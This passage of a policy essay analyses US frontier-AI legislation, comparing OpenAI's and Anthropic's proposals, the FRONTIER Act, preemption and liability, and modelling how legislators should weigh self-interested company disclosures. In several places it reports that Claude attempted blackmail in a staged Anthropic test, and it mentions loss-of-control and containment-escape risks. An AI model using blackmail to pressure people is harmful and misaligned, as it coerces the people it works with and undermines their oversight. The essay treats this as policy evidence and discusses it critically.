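A better argument for the wider build-out is that data centres on American soil are easier for the government to inspect and protect. Anthropic warned that without enough power at home, the United States might push its AI infrastructure abroad. It explained that a gigawatt-scale data centre could take two years to build and that most approvals have to come before construction starts, so a site meant to operate in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026. The security argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on risk findings such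 as Claude's use of blackmail in a test.

The safety findings are as likely to be a reason to oppose fast construction as to support it. In the same paper, Anthropic said that models' capabilities grow predictably with the computing power and energy used to train them. Clark's figures show Claude's score on pathogen work rising by about 30 points in three months. More electricity means more capable models sooner, and whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether safeguards improve as quickly.

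Most of the public argument over the energy requests has been about money. Lehane asked for tax credits that would cover AI data centres, and for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand manufacturing. Senator Warren cited Lehane's letter when she told OpenAI she was concerned that it was laying the groundwork for government guarantees. Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. Congress could make faster permits conditional on safety testing, although Clark did not suggest this. Clark's findings would then have some bearing on the electricity requests.

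## Do the risk findings support the requests on state laws and liability?

Unlike chip controls, which restrict Chinese developers, a federal AI safety law would restrict the American companies that are asking for it. OpenAI and Anthropic described the law they wanted in three documents in 2026. OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated June 2. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10. Anthropic later turned some of its ideas into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the leaked text on October 16.

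*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the main provisions of Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a long reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team.

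The companies disagree most about what should happen to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) credits California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent checks on what developers disclose.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
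|---|---|---|---|
| Risks cited | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that speeds up its own development | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens the other three | Bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as grounds for blocking; separate provisions on automated AI research |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit by a third party; CAISI tests before release, once it has the capacity; periodic assessments by certified organisations | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review of the developer's risk report; government standards and perhaps licensing | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them |
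| Power to block a model | None: CAISI recommends and the developer decides | Yes, with a choice of designs | Only through a federal court, for an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Preemption | Yes, for state laws on the same risks, once a federal framework exists | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for the functions it covers | Yes, for state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
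| Liability | No "blanket safe harbors" | Compliance brings no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability | State common law on liability stays in force |

### From self-improving AI to preemption

The most striking risk claim in OpenAI's blueprint is that today's systems show early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI called this potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, but gave no measurements. (The evaluation group METR published an estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic five months later.)

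The missing numbers barely weaken OpenAI's request for a stronger CAISI. OpenAI wrote that policymakers have no reliable way to measure self-improvement. If so, funding a public body to develop one makes sense whether the effect of self-improvement turns out to be large or small.

The powers that OpenAI would give CAISI fit the risk less well. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before public release, but CAISI could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wrote that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, yet its plan would let a developer release a model that CAISI had found dangerous, provided the developer published the finding and its response. Bad publicity might deter some developers, but it would work least well on a company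 that believed a rival was about to overtake it, and OpenAI expects self-improvement to increase such competitive pressure.

Testing before public release would also come late for this risk, because AI speeds up research inside the company before customers get the model. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking for periodic outside assessments that cover internal use. Those assessments would give CAISI information but, again, no authority to stop anything.

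The blueprint's argument is weakest where it moves from AI self-improvement to overriding state laws. OpenAI's reasons for overriding them are that the hardest safety problems are national or international and that companies need regulatory certainty, and neither reason depends on how fast AI is improving itself. OpenAI also wanted Congress to displace state laws once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, but wanted mandatory testing to begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Congress could follow both recommendations by overriding state laws on the day a statute took effect and starting the tests years later. A legislator who took OpenAI's warning seriously would delay preemption until the tests were running.

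### One finding, opposite conclusions

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June framework, begins with Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic argued that models were advancing so fast that transparency rules were no longer enough. It asked for legal power to block or deter dangerous releases, and opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its proposal.

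The same finding had already helped produce a preemption bill. According to the legal research group LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan eventually backed one, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

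Trahan and Anthropic both reasonably inferred from Mythos that government should act soon. But the vulnerabilities do not show which government should act, or whether one government should stop another from acting.

Anthropic had used a finding in this way before. On June 5, 2025, twenty days before Clark cited the blackmail experiment in his testimony to the House select committee, Dario Amodei described a staged test of Anthropic's newest model in a *New York Times* essay. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that the essay opposed a proposal in President Trump's technology bill to freeze state AI regulation for ten years, and called for federal transparency rules instead. The experiment supports this argument much better than it supports chip controls, because without a disclosure rule another company could find such behaviour and not disclose it.

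### One national rule, or state laws until a strong one exists?

OpenAI's best argument for a single national rule is that the federal government is better able than the states to assess models. A model behaves the same way in Illinois as in California, and only the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons scientists and secure computers for testing it. A state agency would struggle to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work.

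This is a good reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a weak reason to stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans or report accidents, since neither needs classified information. Congress could add federal tests without overriding state disclosure laws.

The case for preemption therefore also assumes that state laws get in the way. Lehane argued that a patchwork of them would confuse consumers and use up money that developers, especially start-ups, could spend on safety. But the concern about start-ups does not apply to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and praised for focusing on large companies and exempting small ones. Anthropic also said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors were already doing, so the extra cost to them should be small.

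OpenAI's own description of the state laws also weakens the patchwork argument. OpenAI said in the blueprint that the three laws share requirements and align with international approaches. Lehane went further in July, writing that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another, a strategy that OpenAI calls reverse federalism. If the laws match, complying with all three costs little more than complying with one. Preemption would then mainly prevent future state laws that require more.

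Massachusetts may be the first case. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a state Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, and was presumably more willing to accept it. In its June framework, Anthropic had already asked for a risk report at least every six months, with an outside review.

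Clark told Congress that Claude's pathogen score had jumped between models released three months apart, which supports frequent evaluation. OpenAI proposed a yearly compliance audit, which could miss several such jumps. It also wanted periodic technical assessments but did not say how often. Lehane had warned in July that states should not carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. In Massachusetts, though, evaluators hired by the developers would do the technical work.

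AI is changing so fast that any rule Congress writes in 2026 will probably be out of date soon, and someone has to be able to correct it. If only Congress can, preemption removes most of the people who might fix a mistake. Losing the states' power to legislate is less serious if a federal agency can update the rule. The three-year limit in the June draft would have reduced this problem by forcing Congress to return to the subject. But three years is still a long time by the companies' own estimates. Hashim reports that Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027.

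A serious counterargument is that the state laws protect people from little. They mostly require companies to write and publish documents and report accidents. Anthropic supported such laws and now says they are insufficient. If Congress offered a working power to stop dangerous models in exchange for taking over disclosure rules from the states, a legislator worried about catastrophe should probably accept. Cimino made a version of this argument. He wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't constrain regulation, and that preemption should be given only in return for a national policy stronger than the states could achieve separately.

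Whether Congress has to make that concession depends on votes, which Anthropic's tests can't predict. The risk findings do support keeping the state laws until the federal replacement works. Keeping them too long would mean some duplicate paperwork for companies, but overriding them too early could leave a period with no enforceable rule while the companies say their models are becoming dangerous.

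Anthropic's condition for preemption fits this reasoning, but it is vaguer than it looks. Congress would have to match "the strongest measures" in the framework, but the framework lists different options for blocking models, some much weaker than others. Anthropic also said that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Two legislators could therefore accept the condition and still disagree about whether a bill met it.

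### How the October draft changed the June proposals

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the leaked bill made him "viscerally angry". Hashim thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

The June framework already contained some of what the critics disliked. In it, Anthropic recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk, the source of the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds. It also suggested requiring an agency to sue before blocking a model, as one possible safeguard against abuse. The list of subjects on which federal law would override state law is also close to the examples Anthropic gave in June.

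The grounds for blocking a model did change. Under the June framework, the agency could seek a remedy if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophe. According to Stanciuc, the October draft would require the risk to be both foreseeable and imminent.

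Suppose a company planned to release a model like Mythos to everyone without safeguards, and its tests showed that the model could find serious flaws in every major operating system. Under the June criteria, an evaluator could call that a significant risk and the government could act. Under the October criteria, the Commerce Department might have to show, before anyone outside the company had used the model, that an attack causing over $1 billion in damage was "imminent". A court might interpret that word broadly. If it didn't, the finding that Anthropic used to justify a power to block releases might not be enough for the government to use that power.

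Anthropic also dropped most of its protections against lenient evaluators. In June it had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. In October it proposed that evaluators certify themselves and that developers be allowed to pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, the same danger Anthropic had warned of in June.

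In court, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Cimino said the aim was an order backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, but as Hashim describes the text, that assessment would have little influence in court.

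The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI thought a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research.

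Together, these provisions fail Anthropic's own test for preemption because they would override state laws in return for a narrower blocking power and weaker outside evaluation than the June framework proposed.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

The critics judged Anthropic's draft against the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. The House bill is stronger in important ways, but the two have more in common than the criticism suggests.

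Both use the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds and require an imminent risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording helps the government because a risk can be present even if the harm is months away.

The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to a judge first, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before a model is suspended. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without notice if the danger left no time for it. After a written finding and a chance for the developer to have a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Mowshowitz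 notes that under Anthropic's draft, the government could still ask for a temporary restraining order without giving notice.

The largest developers would also have to hire evaluators whom the government had licensed and found independent of the AI industry. These evaluators would report at least every six months and would cover models used only inside the company.

Anthropic has good reason to want court review, given June's export controls on its models and its dispute with the Pentagon. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one only if the developer brought a constitutional claim. A hostile official could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks with very little evidence.

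Still, wrongly delaying an order could do more harm than wrongly issuing one. A wrongful order would cost a company weeks of revenue and leave its customers without the service for weeks, while a wrongful delay could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, since the power applies only to risks at least that large. Mowshowitz argued that the government should be able to take a model down before the dispute is settled, because some mistakes with AI are permanent. If a legislator accepts Anthropic's warnings about those mistakes, the FRONTIER Act's sequence makes more sense than Anthropic's. Congress could address the fear of abuse by letting a judge review a provisional order within days.

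The two bills treat preemption similarly. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It drops the June draft's three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent. The word "new" might protect duties that states had already imposed, but Hashim reads the bill as overriding all three state laws. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could sue under the federal rules after notifying the federal government.

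The FRONTIER Act is less rigid than Anthropic's draft because a Commerce official would write the detailed requirements for safety plans and review them every year. But that official could raise, not lower, the computing and spending thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. Anthropic warned in June that dangerous models may need less computing power over time. If it is right, Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller developers.

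### Anthropic's reply

Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language at the request of federal policymakers, and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He wrote that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model, but accepted that it should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He also said it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

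In December, Amodei also admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes a translation of his post. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation.

These explanations are partly believable. A hurried translation of a policy paper into legal language could easily produce a preemption clause that is too broad. Haste less easily explains an instruction to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to everyone else. Negotiators also tend to ask at first for more than they expect to get. If this was Anthropic's opening request, the company was asking for less safety regulation than Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed.

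The episode gives legislators a reason to weigh draft bill text more heavily than policy papers. Someone who read only the June framework would have concluded that Anthropic wanted licensed or rated evaluators and a blocking power with broad grounds. The bill text its lobbyists were handing out contained neither, and the public learned of that text through a leak.

### Liability

Nothing the companies have reported about danger supports protecting them from lawsuits. A developer knows more than anyone else about its model and is in the best position to make it safer. The more harm the model could do, the stronger the reason to make the developer pay for harm it could have prevented. The usual argument for protection is that fear of ruinous damages would keep useful products off the market. That may be true, but it rests on the benefits of AI, and tests of how well a model can design a pathogen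 are irrelevant to it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for general protection in June, although the trade association behind the Austin trip lobbies for it. A safe harbor protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. OpenAI said that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket" safe harbors. That wording would allow partial protection, such as a law from Congress telling courts to presume that a developer had taken proper care if it passed its yearly audit. Anthropic ruled this out by saying that compliance should not create even a presumption against liability under state law.

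The October draft did not openly abandon this position. Cimino said that it preserved state common law on liability, under which injured people can sue for negligence. Calvin's complaint was about a different remedy, a court order that restricts a model before it hurts anyone. The prospect of paying damages may be a sufficient deterrent for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for the catastrophes that these companies describe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and damages cannot undo deaths. Anthropic's draft kept the right to sue afterwards but limited the power to prevent harm, which matters more for the risks that Anthropic emphasises.

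Preemption can also limit liability even if the statute doesn't mention it. Cimino defended preemption as a common feature of American law and gave nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as examples. The Supreme Court has treated lawsuits differently in those two fields. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a state-law award of punitive damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a high-risk device bars most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. The device statute overrides state "requirements", which the Court read to include duties enforced through lawsuits.

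The FRONTIER Act also overrides any state law "or other requirement" that puts new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. Its exception for generally applicable laws probably still allows ordinary negligence suits. The exception is less likely to protect a claim that a developer should have disclosed a danger or hired a better auditor, because disclosure and auditing are areas the Act covers. Congress could remove the doubt by adopting language from Anthropic's June framework, which would expressly protect both statutory and common-law claims.

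The FRONTIER Act does give one group, the licensed evaluators, express immunity. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. The victims would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator who had followed the rules would have a complete defence. Evaluators are likely to be small organisations, and without immunity few would accept the work, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes much of their financial reason to be thorough, and the developer still chooses and pays them. The main discipline left would be the threat of losing their licence, which depends on the government's willingness to revoke it. The companies' risk findings don't settle whether that threat is enough.

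### Where the bills stand after the elections

The Great American AI Act never got past a discussion draft. Its sponsors moved the frontier safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

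Less is public about the talks in the Senate. Lehane wrote in July that members of both chambers had made proposals for a federal framework and that OpenAI had held constructive conversations with many of the leaders involved. He called Obernolte and Trahan's work a productive step and said many of its provisions were worthy of support.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from January. That weakens the argument that any federal law must include preemption to pass, since a Republican, Obernolte, had spent months looking for a Democrat to accept it. Preemption may still be necessary, because a bill would need the signature of President Trump, whose 2025 technology bill included the ten-year freeze on state regulation.

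Anthropic has changed its policy requests. In late November, Amodei published new principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they met a "chilly reception" outside the company. In his December post, he listed what Anthropic would support: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and the power to delay or stop a release on safety grounds. He also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed.

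Anthropic's risk findings support this position better than they supported the October draft, because it adds federal protection without removing state protections. It also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would prevent states from going further on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic plans to support bills that match its principles and seek changes to those that don't. If so, it will have to ask Obernolte and Trahan to rewrite their preemption section. The wording its lobbyists propose will show whether the company's request still includes Amodei's federal minimum, which states could exceed.

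## When does a statement from an interested party count as evidence?

Legislators can judge whether a risk finding supports a policy request, but they usually have to rely on the company for the finding. A company that wants a policy may still report its findings accurately. Economists and political scientists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with a stake in the decision, and their results help legislators decide which of a company's statements to believe.

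### How far a disclosure should change a belief

A disclosure is evidence of a danger to the extent that the company would be less likely to make it if the danger were not real. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the disclosure if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not real. The listener multiplies her earlier odds that the danger is real by this ratio to get the new odds. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) sets out the rule in these terms, and calls news "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth, because such news should not change anyone's mind.

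Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a new model could help an attacker black out a city. Suppose also that the company would be 90% likely to warn her if the danger were real. How much the warning should change her estimate depends on how likely the company would be to give it if the danger were not real.

| Chance of the same warning if the danger is not real | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after no warning |
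|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 1% | 96% | 2% |

In the 60% row the ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%. In the 10% row the ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

A company can raise a false alarm without lying. Its testers may read an ambiguous result as alarming because they were looking for danger, or its lobbyists may drop the testers' qualifications. The company's motives matter because they affect how often it raises false alarms. But a greedy company whose rivals would quickly expose a false claim can give better evidence than a sincere company whose staff routinely read test results as signs of catastrophe.

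The legislator also has to distinguish what a model did in a test from what it would do in real use. Anthropic had little reason to invent Claude's attempted blackmail, so Clark's account is strong evidence that it happened in the test. It is much weaker evidence that Claude would blackmail a real person, because a model that behaved well in real offices might still act out a blackmail scenario that testers had built.

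A warning from a second company would raise her belief from 27% to 36% if that company ran its own tests and was as prone to false alarms as the first. If it was only repeating the first company's finding, it would have given the warning whether or not the finding was right, so her belief should stay at 27%.

Nobody publishes these false-alarm rates, so a legislator has to estimate them from what the company gains by giving the warning, what it would lose if the warning proved wrong, and whether anyone could find out that it was wrong.

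### When nobody can check the statement

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. OpenAI's claim in June 2026 that today's systems show early signs of recursive self-improvement came close to cheap talk, because the company gave no measurements. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides, solves the simplest version of this problem.

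In the AI briefing version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The legislator chooses how strict a policy to adopt, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to equal the danger. The company wants the policy to be stricter than that by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one it wanted.

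Exact, honest reports cannot last under these conditions. If the legislator believed every number, a company with a bias of 0.05 that had found a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45. If she learned to subtract 0.05, it would report 0.50, and any further discount would lead it to exaggerate more.

A company can still be believed if it reports only which of several ranges the danger falls in. The legislator then sets the policy at the middle of that range. A company whose finding lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or companies near the border would switch. Its ideal policy, the border plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges, which requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

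With a bias of 1/20, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit on the scale: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Four would not fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The legislator responds to the three messages with policies of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73.

The most alarming message is therefore the least precise. It covers more than half the scale, so a company that has found a danger of 0.95 gets the same response as one that has found 0.50. The company's known bias hurts it most when the danger is extreme, because the company has no believable way to say so.

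Even so, the three messages remove about 81% of the legislator's uncertainty, measured as variance, so a small bias is a poor reason to ignore someone. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows. At 1/5, the company can convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.1, which removes about 27% of the uncertainty. At 1/4 or more, a second range would have to be longer than the first by at least the length of the whole scale, so only one range is left and the legislator learns nothing from what the company says.

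These are the best possible outcomes. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that another stable outcome always exists, in which the listener ignores the speaker, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. A legislator can bring this about on her own by dismissing every warning as hype.

The calculation assumes that she knows the size and direction of the bias. With AI companies, the direction depends on the request. A developer benefits from alarm about Chinese models when it wants chip controls, but from reassurance about its own models when an official is deciding whether to suspend them. Jiang describes a study by Morgan and Stocken of a similar problem, in which investors cannot tell whether a stock analyst shares their interests. Bad news from the analyst can then be credible even though good news is not.

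The theory also assumes that the company wants a policy only somewhat stricter than the legislator would choose. A company that wanted the strictest possible policy whatever the danger could not credibly say how large the danger was. It might still be able to say credibly which of two dangers was larger. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and cares only that the customer buys one of them. The customer has no reason to believe him if he says both are excellent, but she can believe him about which is better because he gains equally from either sale. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

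An AI company could credibly tell legislators whether hacking or biological weapons deserves attention first if it gained equally from concern about either, but often it would not. OpenAI's request for "strategic compute" relied on the threat of cyberattacks, so a ranking that put pandemics first would have helped it less. Wolitzky doubts that this kind of credibility is robust, because even a slight preference between two goods could determine which one a seller recommends.

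For most claims in a briefing, the speaker would risk something by lying. A witness under oath could be prosecuted, and a lobbyist will need the same offices to listen again next year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with such cases, in which speakers can lie but face a penalty for it. The larger the penalty, the closer a statement comes to one that the speaker cannot fake.

### When someone can check it

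A verifiable disclosure is a statement that the speaker may withhold but cannot fake, because someone can check it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the standard example. A merchant sells boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. He may say anything true about a box, or nothing. If he says that it holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a merchant whose box held seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the merchant does best to state the exact number.

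Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman, and mentioned a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another case. A salesman will never let buyers think his product is worse than it is, because he can prove otherwise. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if no product is underrated, none can be overrated, and every product sells for what it is worth. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman keeps back is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

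If Grossman's argument held for AI companies, legislators could treat silence as bad news, and companies would soon tell them everything. But Grossman assumed that the seller knows the facts and cannot lie, and that checking a claim afterwards costs almost nothing. He contrasted claims that can be checked with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to verify.

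Outsiders can check some of the statements companies make to Congress but not others. Clark opened his written answers with Anthropic's commitment to safe and responsible AI, which readers had to take on trust. He also reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 dangerous questions, and anyone with the questions could check that by downloading the model and asking them. Only agencies with access to Mythos Preview could check the claims made about it in April 2026.

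Extreme skepticism also requires the listener to know which facts the speaker would rather hide. Clark did not tell the committee how often Claude had attempted blackmail. A high rate would have strengthened his warning but made his product look worse, so a legislator who resolved to assume the worst would not know whether to assume a high rate or a low one.

A legislator has limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should therefore assume that anything left out is no more favourable than the weakest fact she heard. If a developer runs 20 tests, and each is equally likely to support its request to any degree from 0 to 100, the results will average about 50, but the best three will average about 90. A legislator can allow for this if she knows that there were 20 tests, but not if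 she thinks there were only three.

This uncertainty about what the speaker knows weakens the theory most. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could detect concealment and did not explore what happens when the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not affect their firm's earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast to release.

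Suppose that half of the merchants in Grossman's apple example never counted their apples, and that the buyer cannot tell which. She can no longer conclude that a silent merchant's box is empty, because he may not know what it holds. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, she should expect a silent merchant's box to hold about 41 apples. Every merchant who has counted fewer than 41 therefore keeps quiet. If 90% of merchants have counted, the cut-off falls to 24. Even if 99% have, those who counted fewer than 9 apples still keep quiet, because the buyer cannot distinguish them from the few who don't know.

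Even a small doubt about whether a company has run a test is therefore enough to let it keep its worst results hidden. Legislators usually have more than a small doubt, because developers choose which tests to run. If a law required every developer to run a particular test, legislators could no longer explain a developer's silence by supposing that it had not run the test. Such a law would pressure developers to disclose their results even if it did not require them to publish.

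### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a statement that harms the person making it, and cheap talk theory partly supports this. In the example with a bias of 1/20, the least alarming message was the most precise. Wolitzky reports a related argument that a speaker known to exaggerate upwards should be able to "confess" credibly that the true value is the lowest possible.

By this reasoning, one of the most believable things Clark told Congress was his concession in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. The concession weakened his case for chip controls, though it also partly served Anthropic's interest by suggesting that DeepSeek's products trailed Claude.

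The harm an admission does to a company explains why the company would not invent a problem, but not why it would admit a real one. It may do so because it has a legal duty to report the problem, fears that an employee will leak it, or wants users to take precautions. These reasons exist only when the problem is real, so together with the harm, they make the admission much more likely if it is true than if it is false.

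An embarrassing admission can lose its credibility when it comes with a profitable request. Suppose that admitting to a dangerous flaw in its model would cost a developer $10 million in lost sales. With nothing to gain, the developer would not make one up. But if it presents the flaw as a reason for a law worth $200 million to the company, inventing or exaggerating the flaw is profitable whenever doing so raises the chance of the law by more than 5 percentage points. The request might move the company from the 10% row of the table to the 60% row. The legislator's belief should then end at 27% instead of 69%, even though the admission is the same.

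How a policy request affects the credibility of a company's admission depends on the request. If the company would get the law anyway, the finding adds nothing to its profit, and the admission still hurts the company. If the law would cost the company money, as independent audits of its own models might, the request makes the admission more credible. However, a law that costs a company money can still help it by costing its rivals more, so determining whether a real request goes against a company's interest requires separate evidence. Timing also matters, because a flaw that a developer described to its customers a year before it asked for anything does not become less believable when its lobbyists mention it.

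A company has much less reason to invent a finding if outsiders can check it. If it were certain to be caught, it would have little to gain from lying, however much the law was worth to it. When a company reports an embarrassing finding while asking for a lucrative policy, legislators should therefore give more weight to whether anyone can check the finding than to how much it embarrasses the company.

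### Rivals with opposed interests

Courts let each side present its evidence and attack the other's. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied when such competition reveals the facts, assuming that parties can withhold evidence but not fake it. They found that a decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusions from what a single party leaves out. Competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who lacks that understanding.

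But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, a legislator needs to understand much less herself. When she is about to make a decision that the full facts would not support, one side would benefit if she knew more, so it has a reason to tell her. This protects even a legislator who takes every fact at face value, as long as that side has the evidence.

On chip controls, the companies with opposed interests have different evidence. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, so it has good reason to look for flaws in Anthropic's argument, but it did not run Anthropic's unpublished tests. OpenAI can test DeepSeek's models as well as Anthropic can, but it has little to gain from disputing a result that makes a shared competitor look dangerous. Agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI on this subject should therefore reassure a legislator less than agreement between Anthropic and Nvidia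 would.

The dispute over the Massachusetts proposal is more useful. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI, and all three know roughly what an outside evaluation every four months would involve. If one of them exaggerated the burden, another would have the knowledge and the motive to correct it.

How legislators consult rival companies also matters. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways for a manager to consult people who know more than she does. Only consulting people with opposed interests in public, one after another, is efficient, resists collusion and involves no unnecessary steps. A method is "efficient" here if everyone ends up as well off as if all the facts had been known from the start. The separate classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee's staff in April 2026 did not work this way, because neither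 company could hear and answer the other. Hearing from a joint witness, such as the head of the Frontier Model Forum, does not work this way either.

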